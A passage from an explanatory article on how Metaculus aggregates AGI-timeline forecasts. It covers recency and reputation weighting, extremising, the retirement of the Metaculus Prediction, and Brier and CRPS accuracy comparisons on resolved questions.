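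This leftover 2.7% is a good reason not to report a mean. Moving it from 2200 to 3000 would make the mean almost 22 years later but wouldn't change the pooled forecast on Metaculus, because the site records only that the probability lies after the range. Manifold's mean of about 2036, in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, comes from a scale that apparently stops at 2100. If so, the mean can't reflect how far beyond 2100 people think AGI might arrive, and a longer scale could give a later year for the same beliefs.

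The median is also affected, but much less. It is the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, counting "never" as a possibility. Some forecasts instead give a median conditional on AGI arriving at all, or arriving before some distant year. For the December 2024 figure, conditioning on arrival before 2200 means removing the 2.7% and finding the date that splits the remaining 97.3% in half. The original curve reaches 48.65% on that date, 1.35 points short of 50%. At the slopes implied by the quartiles, that is roughly three to seven months before January 2032. The correction would be substantial on a question where more people doubted that the event would ever happen.

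On some questions about AGI, much more of the probability is out of range. Metaculus' *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known* asks how many hours before it became publicly known historians will decide the system came online. The range stops at 10,000 hours, a little over a year, and the 60 forecasters put 16.8% of the pooled probability above that. Their median was 1,210 hours and their upper quartile was 5,320, both within the range. If more than a quarter of the probability had been above 10,000 hours, the upper quartile could only have been given as "more than 10,000 hours", and if more than half had been, there would have been no numerical median either.

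### What the site displays

Metaculus has shown visitors different amounts of this information as the site's design has changed. When 1,421 people had forecast on general AI, the top of the page gave the Community Prediction only as a date, 29 November 2031. A table underneath gave the quartiles and the share after 2199, and it included times of day, with the median at 8:30 a.m. By the time 1,437 people had forecast, Metaculus had added the quartiles in brackets to the date at the top. On the page with 1,499 forecasters, the table rounded the quartiles to 2026, 2030 and 2038, which is about as much precision as is justified, but the line above it still gave exact days.

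By October 2025, Anthony's question on weakly general AI again showed a single date without brackets. Directly below the date was a list of "key factors", with votes on whether each would make AGI come earlier or later. The factors included a war over Taiwan and an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, which had 22 votes. In the February 2026 copy of the general AI page, the estimate also no longer included the day of the month and read "Apr 2033".

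Many people will see the forecast in the list of questions without opening the question itself. A copy of that list from early 2026 shows a single estimate, and another from later that year includes the quartiles in brackets. Neither format includes the probability assigned to dates after 2199, which appears only in the table on the question's own page.

A graph should be the best remedy because it makes the skew obvious, but the chart on that February 2026 page may have left out part of the range. Its labels ran from 2020 to 2079, although forecasters could put probability on any date up to December 2199. If the chart stopped where its labels did, it omitted the last 120 years. In a lognormal curve with the December 2024 quartiles, about 8% of the probability lies beyond 2079, more than the table on the page would have counted as out of range.

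## The Metaculus Prediction: weighting by track record, and its retirement

The Metaculus Prediction, the site's second aggregate, ran for more than seven years, but most readers of the AGI questions never saw it. Wikipedia's *Metaculus* dates its launch to June 2017, before either AGI question opened. The Community Prediction gives a beginner's forecast almost the same weight as one the site's best forecaster enters a minute later. The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to forecasters with better track records, then corrected for errors people tend to make.

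In its FAQ, Metaculus says it aims for a prediction that is ideally "better than the best of the community". It once asked its users about this in a question titled *Is the Metaculus prediction better than all users?* The 83 people who forecast on the question gave a 50% chance of yes, and it resolved as no. An aggregate can still be useful without beating every user, because nobody knows in advance which user will do best.

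### The reputation score

Metaculus measured past performance with an internal reputation score. Each time a question resolved, Metaculus compared the user's points with those of the other forecasters, on a scale with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The user's reputation was roughly the average of these results over time. New users started at −0.5, a twentieth of a standard deviation below the mean, so Metaculus in effect treated a newcomer as a roughly average forecaster.

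An average of this kind has to change slowly because a single result is mostly luck. If all questions counted equally, a forecaster with a reputation of zero after 100 questions would gain only 0.2 from an exceptional score of +20 on the next. Suppose a forecaster is better than average by 2 points per question. After 25 questions, the random error in their average is 10/√25 = 2 points, as large as their advantage. It takes about 100 questions to reduce the error to 1 point, which is when their skill starts to be distinguishable from luck.

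Reputation depended on how early people forecast as well as how accurately. Users accumulated points over the life of a question, so someone who joined near the end usually earned few, even with an excellent forecast. If the other forecasters averaged more than zero points, the latecomer's reputation went down.

The points were controversial. *Mantic Monday*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared Metaculus with PredictIt, a real-money prediction market. Anyone who guessed randomly in a thousand PredictIt markets would lose a lot of money, whereas Metaculus users gained slightly, on average, just by making a forecast. Aguirre (2021) defended this bonus in *A Primer on the Metaculus Scoring Rule*, arguing, according to *Mantic Monday*, that the site is more useful when more people forecast. The objection applies less to the reputation score than to a ranking by total points. Reputation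 was an average of the differences between forecasters' points on each question, and those differences stay the same if everyone gets five extra points for taking part.

### What Metaculus published about the method

The reputation score is the best documented part of the Metaculus Prediction. Metaculus named the other steps but kept the algorithm proprietary. When a reader asked how the site calculated the prediction, christian, a Metaculus employee, pointed to Aguirre's primer as the best resource. The primer explains how forecasters earn points, which are only an input to the weights.

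| Step | What Metaculus made public | What stayed proprietary |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | The starting value and the comparison with other forecasters' points | The exact averaging formula |
| Weighting | People with better past performance counted more | How much more, and whether recency also counted |
| Calibration | A model adjusted each user's forecasts | The size and form of the adjustments |
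| Extremising | The algorithm made forecasts more confident | How strongly, and by what method on date questions |

Calibration here means correcting a forecast for the forecaster's usual errors. If events that a user gives an 80% chance happen only 65% of the time, a model can treat that user's next "80%" as 65%. On a date question, it might widen the curves of someone whose curves have been too narrow, or move someone's dates later if events usually took longer than they expected. Metaculus learned these corrections from individual forecasts and track records, and they could have moved an AGI date even if all forecasters had been weighted equally.

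Metaculus also calculated a "Metaculus postdiction", which is easy to confuse with the Metaculus Prediction. The postdiction used data from all other questions for its calibration, even those that resolved later. Nobody could have known those later results when the question was open, so a good score for the postdiction doesn't show that the Metaculus Prediction was equally good.

### Levels and tachyons

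Users had to unlock the Metaculus Prediction for at least part of its existence. According to christian, they needed a high enough level on the site and then had to spend tachyons, the site's own currency, on each question. The reader who had asked about the method also wanted the value for a question about a global catastrophe, and christian offered to send it in a private message.

A journalist looking up an AGI date was unlikely to go through this. The Community Prediction was freely visible at the top of the page, so people quoted it, regardless of which of the two was more accurate. The restriction may at least have kept users from copying the site's best estimate into their own forecasts.

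The Metaculus API, which lets software read the site's data, was another possible route. Metaculus officially launched it in February 2023, when *christian's Quick takes* (christian, 2023) advertised aggregate forecasts on more than 7,000 questions. By 2024 the API had separate fields for the two predictions, but Metaculus may not have filled them in for every user and every open question.

### Whether a track record carries over to AGI

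Weighting forecasters by skill can reduce the error of their combined forecast. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors, with a variance of 1 for the better forecaster and 2 for the other. An equal average of their forecasts has an error variance of 0.75. Giving the better forecaster two thirds of the weight, the best possible split, reduces it to 0.67.

But the site has to work out which forecaster is better. If it mistakenly gives two thirds of the weight to the worse one, the error variance rises to 1.0. Compared with a simple average, the mistake adds three times as much variance as the correct weights remove. Weights estimated from limited data are noisy, which is one reason simple averages are often hard to beat, a finding statisticians call the forecast combination puzzle.

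*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of forecasting competitions, found that traits measured with psychological tests were useful predictors of accuracy when there was little past performance data, but past performance became the stronger predictor as results accumulated. The study also found the resulting estimates of accuracy useful for weighting forecasters in an aggregate. This supports using a reputation score on questions similar to the ones where people earned it.

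AGI questions are different because forecasters could earn reputation only from resolved questions, and most of those were about events a few months or years away. An AI specialist who forecast only on long-range questions might have had hardly any that had resolved, so their reputation would still have been close to −0.5. Someone with several hundred good forecasts on elections and epidemics could have had a much higher reputation, and their forecast of the AGI date would have counted for more.

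The second person may have deserved the extra weight. Habits such as looking up how often similar events have happened, or admitting uncertainty, are useful on almost any question. But a forecaster can do well on next month's events by following the news closely, which helps little in judging whether AI progress will continue at its current rate for fifteen years.

Counting only AI questions would solve part of the problem. In *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (2023), Metaculus said its AI categories covered technical capabilities and hardware, but also funding, company strategies, laws, export bans and the popularity of research fields. It argued that accurate knowledge of these matters is necessary for forecasting AGI in all but the very long term, but may not be sufficient. It added that a good record on all of them would not guarantee accuracy on any specific AI question. Metaculus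 called choosing which questions to judge forecasters on an open problem.

Even doubtful reputation weights move the date only if forecasters' reputations correlate with their forecasts. In the earlier two-group example, shifting ten percent of the weight from one group to the other moved the pooled median by about two years. Reputation weights would have had that large an effect only if they had favoured one group.

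### Extremising a yes-or-no forecast

Extremising means making an aggregate more confident than the forecasts that went into it. *Aggregating Forecasts*, a set of teaching slides, gives a good argument for it, using the example of three students writing briefings. Each starts with even odds and finds a different piece of evidence, such as a statement by a US Federal Reserve official or a report by the bank JP Morgan, that favours the same answer by 3 to 1. Working alone, each arrives at odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, so the average is also 75%. If they shared their evidence, and the three pieces were independent, the odds would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96%.

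Since the site sees only the three answers of 75%, it has to guess how much the evidence overlaps. A common method is to raise the odds to a power a:

new odds = (old odds)^a

With a = 3, the average of 75% becomes 96%, which is the right answer for the students. If all three had read the same report, the right answer would be 75%, and a should be 1. Values between 1 and 3 suit partly overlapping evidence. With a = 1.5, for example, 80% becomes 89%, 60% becomes 65% and 20% becomes 11%. A forecast of 50% doesn't move, because its odds are 1 to 1 and any power of 1 is 1.

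Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argued in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that two separate problems can make an aggregate too cautious. The first is that people, like the students, know they have only part of the evidence, so they stay close to where they started. The second is that random errors near the end of the scale pull an average towards 50%. If the right answer is 97%, a careless forecaster can be too low by 30 points but too high by only 3. A median largely avoids the second problem if errors in either direction are equally common, but it doesn't avoid the first.

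Metaculus said it extremised to compensate for "systematic human cognitive biases". It is hard to say how much compensation its forecasters needed, because the amount seems to have changed. By one calculation, Metaculus's aggregate was underconfident by 22% before 2020 and by only 4% afterwards. An analyst can find a power that would have improved the scores of almost any set of past forecasts, but applying the same power to new forecasts can make them worse if the forecasters have since become more confident.

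The case for strong extremising is weaker for AGI than in the students' example, because much of the forecasters' evidence overlaps. They follow the same model releases and can read the same arguments in the comments.

### Extremising a date

A date has no natural equivalent of 50%. The site could use several methods to make the pooled distribution more confident. Some would change the reported AGI date by years, and others would not change it.

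One method is to treat the cumulative curve as a series of yes-or-no questions (will AGI arrive by 2030, by 2031 and so on) and extremise each answer. Applying this with a = 1.5 to the December 2024 forecast for the first general AI system lowers the chance by July 2027 from 25% to 16% and raises the chance by April 2043 from 75% to 84%. The chance by January 2032 stays at 50%, so the median date doesn't move, but the range around it narrows. On the lognormal curve that roughly fits these figures, the new quartiles would be in mid-2028 and mid-2038, about 10 years apart instead of almost 16.

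Another method is to raise the probability of each individual year to the power a and then rescale the years so that they add up to 100% again. Likely years gain at the expense of unlikely ones, and the forecast concentrates around its peak. The AGI curves peak well before their medians, so the median moves earlier. For a lognormal curve with median wait M and spread σ, the new median is

M × e^(−σ²(a − 1)/a)

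With the December 2024 values of M = 7.0 years and σ = 1.45, and again a = 1.5, the wait falls to about 3.5 years. The median date would move from January 2032 to mid-2028 even if no forecaster changed their prediction.

That shift also depends on how the site divides up time. With equal years, extremising brings the median AGI date forward by three and a half years. If the periods instead grew by a constant factor (one to two years away, two to four, four to eight), the lognormal curve would be symmetric around its median, and the same power would narrow it without moving the median. Forecasters have expressed no opinion on which division to use.

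Calibration can move the median under the first method too. If events had usually come later than the forecasters expected, a model might multiply all the odds of arrival by 0.8. The new median would be the date at which the old curve reached 55.6%. At the slopes estimated earlier from the 2026 quartiles for general AI, that date is roughly 7 to 16 months after the old median.

Metaculus never published which method it used for dates, but its staff described one effect of extremising on questions with a continuous range of answers, which include date questions. Replying to comments on Metaculus's analysis of AI forecasts, they explained that the Community Prediction was already overconfident on the worst-performing of these questions, and that extremising made this worse. In that analysis, the Metaculus Prediction did better than the Community Prediction on yes-or-no AI questions but slightly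 worse on continuous ones, as one would expect if the algorithm narrowed curves that were already too narrow. This is a reason to be careful about preferring the Metaculus Prediction for AGI dates just because it used more information about the forecasters.

### Rival methods at the 2022 hackathon

In 2022, after its users had made a million forecasts, Metaculus let outsiders analyse its complete dataset for the first time, in a hackathon with more than $10,000 in prizes. It accepted 30 applications, and several winners tried to improve on its aggregates.

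Peter Wildeford, an outsider to Metaculus, averaged forecasts as log odds (the logarithm of the odds, so 50% is zero) and extremised only some of the results. Metaculus reported that this fairly simple rule outperformed the Metaculus Prediction, its own trained model. It gave no figures in its announcement, so the margin could be small, and a method designed on past questions tends to look good on those questions.

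Vasily Artyukhov extremised the Community Prediction by an amount that depended on how closely forecasts clustered in time, and found that extremising more when they were highly clustered helped somewhat. On the AGI questions, clusters probably follow major AI releases, so this rule would make the aggregate most confident just after a release. His result doesn't show that this would improve forecasts of events decades away.

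Javier Prieto and Sarthak Agrawal combined the principles behind the site's two aggregates. They weighted each forecast by its recency, the forecaster's reputation, how often the forecaster updated on average, and how large those updates were. Under a rule like this, an old forecast from someone with an excellent record could keep some of the influence it would lose if forecasts were weighted by recency alone.

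### The 2024 rewrite and the retirement

Metaculus published the code of its October 2024 rewrite under the BSD-2-Clause licence, which lets others reuse and change it. Metaculus reported that a dozen organisations have since made their own copies of the code and that a third of its contributors are from outside Metaculus. The changes to the API had a more immediate effect on people studying the AGI dates than the code's release did.

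In the old API, the two aggregates were in fields called "community_prediction" and "metaculus_prediction". The new API has a common section for aggregations, where the Community Prediction is called "recency_weighted", as christian explained in *Updates to Metaculus API*. The new name describes the type of aggregate. Metaculus also removed two older fields, for the unweighted and recency-weighted versions of the Community Prediction. Programs that collected AGI dates under the old names needed new code, so an automatically collected series may have a gap in October 2024, or may join two fields that the collector only assumed were the same.

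The Metaculus Prediction remained after the rewrite, since christian's instructions included a place for it. Metaculus retired it the following month. In its FAQ, Metaculus says it deprecated the aggregate in November 2024 but doesn't explain why.

Several reasons could each explain why Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction, though it has not confirmed any of them. The FAQ reports almost no advantage in accuracy over the Community Prediction for questions that resolved in 2021, and a trained model takes more work to maintain than a fixed formula. A proprietary algorithm also fitted badly with an open-source site. Finally, the reputation score depended on Metaculus points, which the site had by then moved to a section for legacy scores. It had replaced them with Baseline scores, which compare a forecast with an impartial baseline, and Peer scores, which compare it with other people's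 forecasts. Keeping the Metaculus Prediction would have meant either rebuilding reputation on the new scores or continuing to rely on a measure that Metaculus calls obsolete.

The FAQ mentions no replacement that weights forecasters by track record. The Community Prediction is the only current aggregate it explains. Another passage, which apparently predates the retirement, still uses the present tense to describe track records as an input to the Metaculus Prediction.

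Visitors can now see the Metaculus Prediction only in the Aggregation Explorer, a Metaculus tool that recomputes a question's aggregate under different rules. It is kept there as a record of what the system estimated at the time. For the AGI questions, readers can use this record to compare the Metaculus Prediction with the Community Prediction up to November 2024, but it doesn't show how reputation weights would change the aggregate of forecasts made since. An article from 2025 or 2026 that gives "the Metaculus prediction" for AGI is almost certainly quoting the Community Prediction.

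## Accuracy tests on resolved questions

Metaculus has well over a thousand resolved yes-or-no questions, so analysts can check whether weighting forecasts by recency or track record made its aggregates more accurate. Recency weights clearly helped on these questions. Track-record weights helped much less overall, though they may have helped more when the outcome was still far off. Very few tests use questions that ask for a date.

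### Recency weights

Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, compared several aggregates on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, using Metaculus's recency weights and then equal weights. The Brier scores were:

| Aggregate | Recency weights | Equal weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.138 | 0.016 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.013 |
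| Mean of log odds | 0.116 | 0.130 | 0.014 |
| Mean of probabilities, extremised | 0.112 | 0.127 | 0.015 |
| Mean of log odds, extremised | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.015 |

Recency weights improved every aggregate by about the same amount. For the mean of probabilities, they reduced the typical miss, which is roughly the square root of the Brier score, from 37 to 35 percentage points. With recency weights, switching from the mean to the median lowered the Brier score by only 0.001. Both choices matter less than having a crowd of forecasters at all, since always answering 36%, the share of questions that resolved yes, scored 0.230. The extremised rows slightly overstate the accuracy of extremising because Sevilla tuned its strength on the same questions.

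The first row is the most relevant to AGI dates, because Metaculus probably calculates them using a recency-weighted mean of probabilities. Metaculus has said that it averages forecasters' distributions by default for numeric questions.

A related test on 856 questions compared only recency-weighted aggregates. It gave 0.122 for the mean, 0.121 for the median and 0.116 for the mean of log odds, the same as in the table. This adds little confirmation, because Sevilla adapted an existing script and probably used most of the same questions.

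Recency weighting may help partly because of the kind of questions on Metaculus. Nearly all the yes-or-no questions are about whether something will happen by a deadline, and the right answer changes as time passes, even without news. Suppose an event has a steady 50% chance of happening per year, and the deadline is a year away. If it hasn't happened after eleven months, the chance of it happening in the last month is only about 6%. Someone who entered 50% at the start and never returned is now far off, even if they haven't changed their mind about anything. Recency weighting removes many of these outdated forecasts.

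The passage of time alone makes old AGI forecasts less outdated than old forecasts on yes-or-no questions, though developments in AI can still make them badly out of date. Suppose someone's curve from 2022 put 10% of its probability on dates that have since passed. Removing that 10% and rescaling the rest moves their median to the date at which the old curve reached 55%. The gain of 0.016 from recency weights on yes-or-no questions therefore probably overstates their benefit for an AGI date.

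The crowds were also smaller, with a median of 78 forecasters across about 850 of these questions. Under Metaculus's formula, the newest 10 or 11 of 78 forecasters, about 13%, hold half the weight. On a question with 1,900 forecasters, the newest 3% hold half the weight. Nobody seems to have tested whether the formula still works well when such a small share of the crowd has that much influence.

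### When to score a forecast

The Brier score of a forecast that changes over time depends on which days are counted. Suppose the aggregate on a question stays at 60% for 90 days and then rises to 99% for the last 10 days, and the event happens. Its score is 0.0001 on the final day, which is almost perfect, but 0.144 when averaged over all 100 days. Someone making a decision in the first month would have had the 60% forecast, so the average is a better guide to how useful the aggregate was.

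Sevilla didn't say when the forecasts were scored, but the scores look like those of final forecasts. In another comparison from roughly the same period, the Community Prediction scored 0.121 at resolution, the same as Sevilla's weighted median, and 0.153 averaged over each question's life. Scoring near the end probably favours recency weights, since the last forecasters have seen the most news.

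Metaculus's track record page also scored its two aggregates at fixed times before each question resolved:

| Time before resolution | Questions | Metaculus Prediction | Community Prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.005 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.106 | 0.112 | 0.006 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.109 | 0.127 | 0.018 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.111 | 0.145 | 0.034 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.104 | 0.133 | 0.029 |
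| 5 years | 8 | 0.182 | 0.278 | 0.096 |

The Metaculus Prediction's advantage was nearly seven times as large a year before resolution as at resolution. This makes sense if skill and corrections for bias matter most while the outcome is still uncertain. Near resolution, an average forecaster who reads the news may do as well as the best one.

The rows cover different questions, because only a question that was open for at least a year can have a score from a year before resolution. Long-running questions also resolve yes somewhat less often, which makes a good score easier to get. Answering 10% every time scores 0.09 if 10% of the questions resolve yes, but if half do, the best constant answer scores 0.25. So although the Metaculus Prediction scored better three years before resolution than one year before, it didn't necessarily get worse as the outcome approached. Comparing the two aggregates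 within a row is safer.

The five-year row covers only eight questions, which is too few to rely on. If the forecasts were all 80%, a different outcome on one question would change the average by 0.075, which is most of the gap.

### Track-record weights and the disputed 24%

Across all questions, the Metaculus Prediction was only slightly more accurate than the simpler Community Prediction. In its FAQ, Metaculus gives Brier scores of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the Community Prediction on questions that resolved in 2021. In April 2023, its track record page showed scores of 0.122 and 0.127 on 1,735 yes-or-no questions, averaged over the time each question was open. That difference of 0.005 means the Community Prediction's typical miss was larger by less than one percentage point.

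One writer claimed a far larger advantage: from 2015 to 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had supposedly outperformed the community median by 24% on yes-or-no questions and by 9% on continuous ones, which ask for a number or a date. A critic who checked the yes-or-no figures couldn't find 24% anywhere:

| Questions | Scored at | Metaculus Prediction | Community Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years | Resolution | 0.116 | 0.121 |
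| All years | Close | 0.116 | 0.123 |
| All years | Average over life | 0.146 | 0.153 |
| From July 2018 | Resolution | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| From July 2018 | Close | 0.113 | 0.105 |
| From July 2018 | Average over life | 0.156 | 0.147 |

The critic preferred the later period because Metaculus only introduced the algorithm in June 2017, so any value for a question that resolved before then must have been calculated afterwards. From July 2018, the Community Prediction was ahead of the Metaculus Prediction at every scoring time, on both the Brier and logarithmic scores. On continuous questions, however, the Metaculus Prediction was 3% to 5% ahead in both periods.

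The writer replied that the 24% came from the Metaculus postdiction, which had an average log score of 0.519 on 885 questions, compared with 0.419 for the community. Higher scores are better, and the postdiction's score is about 24% higher. But the postdiction relies on hindsight, so the critic was right that the figure doesn't describe the Metaculus Prediction.

A percentage is also a poor way to compare log scores, because it depends on where the scale's zero is. This scale apparently gives 0 to a forecast of 50% and 1 to a perfect forecast. The same improvement is 17% when measured as a share of the gap between the community's score and a perfect score.

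Researchers can avoid hindsight by using only results known at the time. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) uses 694,442 forecasts on 303 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a large US forecasting tournament. It combines recency weights with accuracy weights based only on questions that had resolved before each forecast. For one group of models, it also drops forecasts made before a participant's first question had resolved, leaving 619,873 forecasts.

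The Metaculus Prediction did better again in the 2023 scores, but not in the critic's figures from July 2018. Metaculus kept refining the algorithm, so it may have improved. The site may also have rescored old questions with a newer version. Either way, the evidence doesn't support an overall advantage of more than about 0.01 in Brier score.

The larger gap in Sevilla's table, between 0.111 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.121 for the weighted median, may reflect a difference in the questions covered. The first figure covers only 774 of the 899 questions, and the other 125 may have been harder or easier.

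### Small groups of top forecasters

If track records matter, one alternative is to use only the best forecasters' predictions. Nikos Bosse, who posts as nikos, tested this on yes-or-no questions. He disclosed that he worked for Metaculus and said he didn't think this had influenced the analysis. Metaculus benefits from a result that favours large crowds, though he also reported results that favoured the top forecasters.

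For each question, he ranked users by the reputation they had before it opened. He then calculated a recency-weighted median for the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 of them, and another for everyone else. He scored both medians over the life of the question. He repeated the comparison with higher minimum numbers of forecasters, from 1,033 questions with at least 50 to 27 questions with at least 600.

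The top five forecasters did worse than everyone else combined. Top groups of 20 or more did better than the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but on questions with more forecasters the rest always did better on average. No top group clearly beat the full crowd, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters the top groups did worse. Removing the forecasters with the lowest reputations also made the crowd slightly less accurate. The Metaculus Prediction, which includes everyone but gives better forecasters more weight, beat the other methods in most comparisons.

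A reader pointed out that the top forecasters' forecasts might have been older than the crowd's. In a crowd of 200, somebody updates almost every week, whereas ten good forecasters may all go months without updating. Bosse thought this probably explained a sizeable part of the result. The test therefore doesn't show whether ten top forecasters would beat the crowd if asked for a new forecast every month.

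*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) largely avoids the problem by using only the first thirty forecasts on each question, all made within two weeks of its opening. The study ranked the forecasts by various indicators of quality and compared the top ten and top twenty with all thirty. The median was generally more accurate than the mean. Some ways of selecting forecasts improved on the median of all thirty, but fewer than improved on their mean. The plain median was therefore hard to improve on even though all the forecasts were recent.

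Other recent work mostly compares AI forecasters with the Community Prediction. *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* describes a continuous ranking of AI models on Metaculus questions, in which bots come close to the Community Prediction but remain behind professional forecasters. This kind of comparison can show that the aggregate is accurate, but not how much its weights contribute to that accuracy.

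### Kairosis

Metaculus's formula weights each forecast only by its position in the order of submission. In *Kairosis*, Hassoun, Powell and MacKay proposed estimating when the crowd's opinion last really shifted and giving most of the weight to forecasts made since then.

The method starts by assuming a one in ten chance that a shift falls between any two consecutive forecasts. If there are R forecasts so far, the starting probability that the last shift came just after forecast r is

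p(1 − p)^(R−r), with p = 0.1

It then sorts the forecasts into five bins (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). For each moment when opinion could have last shifted, it calculates how well two separate patterns of opinion, one before and one after, explain the number of forecasts in each bin. Moments that split the forecasts into two fairly consistent groups become more probable. Each forecast's weight is the probability that the last shift happened before it, and the aggregate is the weighted median.

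An artificial example in the paper has three possible moments for the shift, with probabilities of 0.5%, 95.9% and 3.7% after these calculations. Forecasts made before the first moment get no weight. Those between the first and second get 0.5% of the full weight, those between the second and third get about 96%, and later ones get the full weight. The weight therefore jumps at the second moment, when opinion probably changed, whereas a recency formula would increase it smoothly over time.

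Hassoun and colleagues tested the method on 650 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, which were open for 145 days on average. They scored each aggregate at an early, a middle and a late point:

| Weights | Brier score, weighted median | Brier score, weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Kairosis | 0.137 | 0.140 |
| Equal | 0.143 | 0.147 |
| Newest 20% of forecasts only | 0.143 | 0.144 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 | 0.149 |

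The kairosis median is probably slightly more accurate than the equally weighted median. On a scale where the equally weighted median scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1, the kairosis median averaged 0.060, with a standard deviation of 0.009.

More surprisingly, exponential decay did worse than equal weights, which appears to contradict Sevilla. But this decay was very steep, giving half the weight to the newest seven forecasts. On a question with 893 forecasts, the average number, Metaculus's formula would give half the weight to about the newest 40 if each came from a different person. Scoring at early and middle points also favors recency less than scoring at the end does. Moderate recency weighting seems to help accuracy, but extreme weighting seems to hurt it.

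Hassoun and colleagues did not test Metaculus's own formula, so it remains unknown whether kairosis would beat the Community Prediction. Their data also didn't identify forecasters. The equal weights therefore applied to every forecast ever made, including those that the same person had since replaced, and this probably made equal weighting look worse than it would on Metaculus. (Metaculus supplied the data, and Bosse was one of two employees who commented on the work.)

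Anonymous data would cause a problem on the AGI questions. If an impressive new AI model prompted 60 people who already expected AGI soon to start forecasting, kairosis would probably detect a shift and give less weight to earlier forecasts, even though nobody had changed their mind. A version that tracked individuals could check whether the same people had changed their forecasts.

The paper's appendix applies kairosis to more than 200 numeric questions, the closest these tests come to checking recency weights on anything but yes-or-no questions. On the same 0-to-1 scale, the kairosis median averaged 0.042, with a standard deviation of 0.027, so the result could easily be chance. Keeping only the newest 20% of forecasts scored −0.709, much worse than equal weights, though with a standard deviation of 0.377. These results don't support the idea that recency weights help as much on numeric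 questions as on yes-or-no ones. They may not carry over to Metaculus's date questions, however, because the tests combined single numbers and Metaculus combines whole curves on those questions.

### Results on AI questions

AI questions are a small part of the record, and the two aggregates differed more on them than on questions in general. Metaculus scored its forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 continuous ones about AI in its 2023 analysis, averaging over the time each question was open:

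| AI questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Uninformed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no (Brier score) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| Continuous (CRPS) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

CRPS stands for continuous ranked probability score. To calculate it, rescale the question's range to run from 0 to 1, treat every point x in the range as a yes-or-no question (will the answer be x or lower?), and average the Brier scores:

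CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{outcome ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the answer is at most x, and the second term is 1 if the answer is at most x and 0 otherwise. For a date question, each x is a date, such as 2027 or 2028, and F(x) is the forecast probability that the event will have happened by then. Lower scores are better.

On the continuous questions, the difference was clearer in the logarithmic score, which punishes overconfidence more severely than CRPS. The Community Prediction scored 0.969 and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.842 (higher is better). For AGI dates, this gives a better reason to prefer the Community Prediction than the yes-or-no results do, though 88 questions is a modest sample and not all of them were about dates.

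The debate about these scores began with a narrower set of AI questions, on which the Community Prediction scored 0.237. Critics called this close to chance. Metaculus replied that 0.207 on the full set was clearly better than the chance score of 0.25, and that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a mediocre score when the events are uncertain. If the true chance of an event is 40%, the expected score of a 40% forecast is 0.24. In a simulation, Metaculus found that even if the Community Prediction's probabilities had been exactly right, it would have scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

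The Community Prediction scored worse long before questions resolved. Six months ahead, it scored 0.240 on 21 AI questions. A year ahead, it scored 0.254 on 13 questions, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The Metaculus Prediction did much better, scoring 0.119 and 0.107. If that gap held up on a larger sample, it would be a strong argument against retiring the Metaculus Prediction, but with only 13 questions, a few surprising outcomes could have produced much of it.

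The Metaculus Prediction's scores differ between sources. For what appear to be the same 64 yes-or-no questions, its score was 0.160 on the track record page in April 2023 and 0.182 in Metaculus's analysis. The Community Prediction's scores, 0.210 and 0.207, nearly match. Different averaging methods or versions of the algorithm could explain the discrepancy, but it is almost as large as the advantage over the Community Prediction that Metaculus reported.

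Even fewer date questions about AI have resolved. An analysis from before 2023 found 41 such questions on Metaculus, of which seven had resolved. Six of the seven events came earlier than the community expected, and five came before the lower quartile of its forecast. But questions about early events resolve first, and the other 34 were still open, including all those where the event was running late. The results therefore don't show that forecasters generally underestimated the speed of AI progress.

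The analyst dealt with this by asking how many of all 41 events should have happened by then, according to forecasts made a quarter of the way through each question's life:

| Forecast chance of having happened | Questions | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

The forecasts in the last three rows implied that at least 5.75 of the 11 events would happen, and four did. This suggests that forecasters expected events somewhat too early, but the difference is less than two events, and perhaps one of the five questions in the last row should have resolved as well.

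The same analysis found clearer signs of overconfidence on 16 numeric questions. Only two answers fell between the forecasts' quartiles, where about half should fall. If the forecasts had been well calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or fewer answers falling there would have been about 0.2%. An AGI curve with the same fault would have too narrow an interquartile range, even if its median were right.

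Outside AI, christian shared results from a contest with date questions, in which people forecast the peak week of hospital admissions in ten US states during the 2023–24 flu season. An aggregate weighted by past performance tended to be more accurate than an equally weighted one, although its median was too late until the peak had passed. These forecasters got feedback within months on a disease that peaks every winter, so their track records were probably far more informative than a track record can be for AGI.

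### Overlapping samples

Most of these tests draw on the same growing archive of resolved Metaculus questions, so five tests that agree don't amount to five independent confirmations. If the first sample, with n questions, lies entirely within a second with N questions, and the questions themselves are independent, the correlation between the two average scores is

√(n/N)

If all 856 questions in the related test were among Sevilla's 899, the correlation between the two results is 0.98, so the second was almost certain to match the first. If all 899 were also among the 1,735 questions on the track record page in 2023, the correlation between Sevilla's result and the page's is 0.72. A lucky run of questions before 2022 would therefore still influence the later figures.

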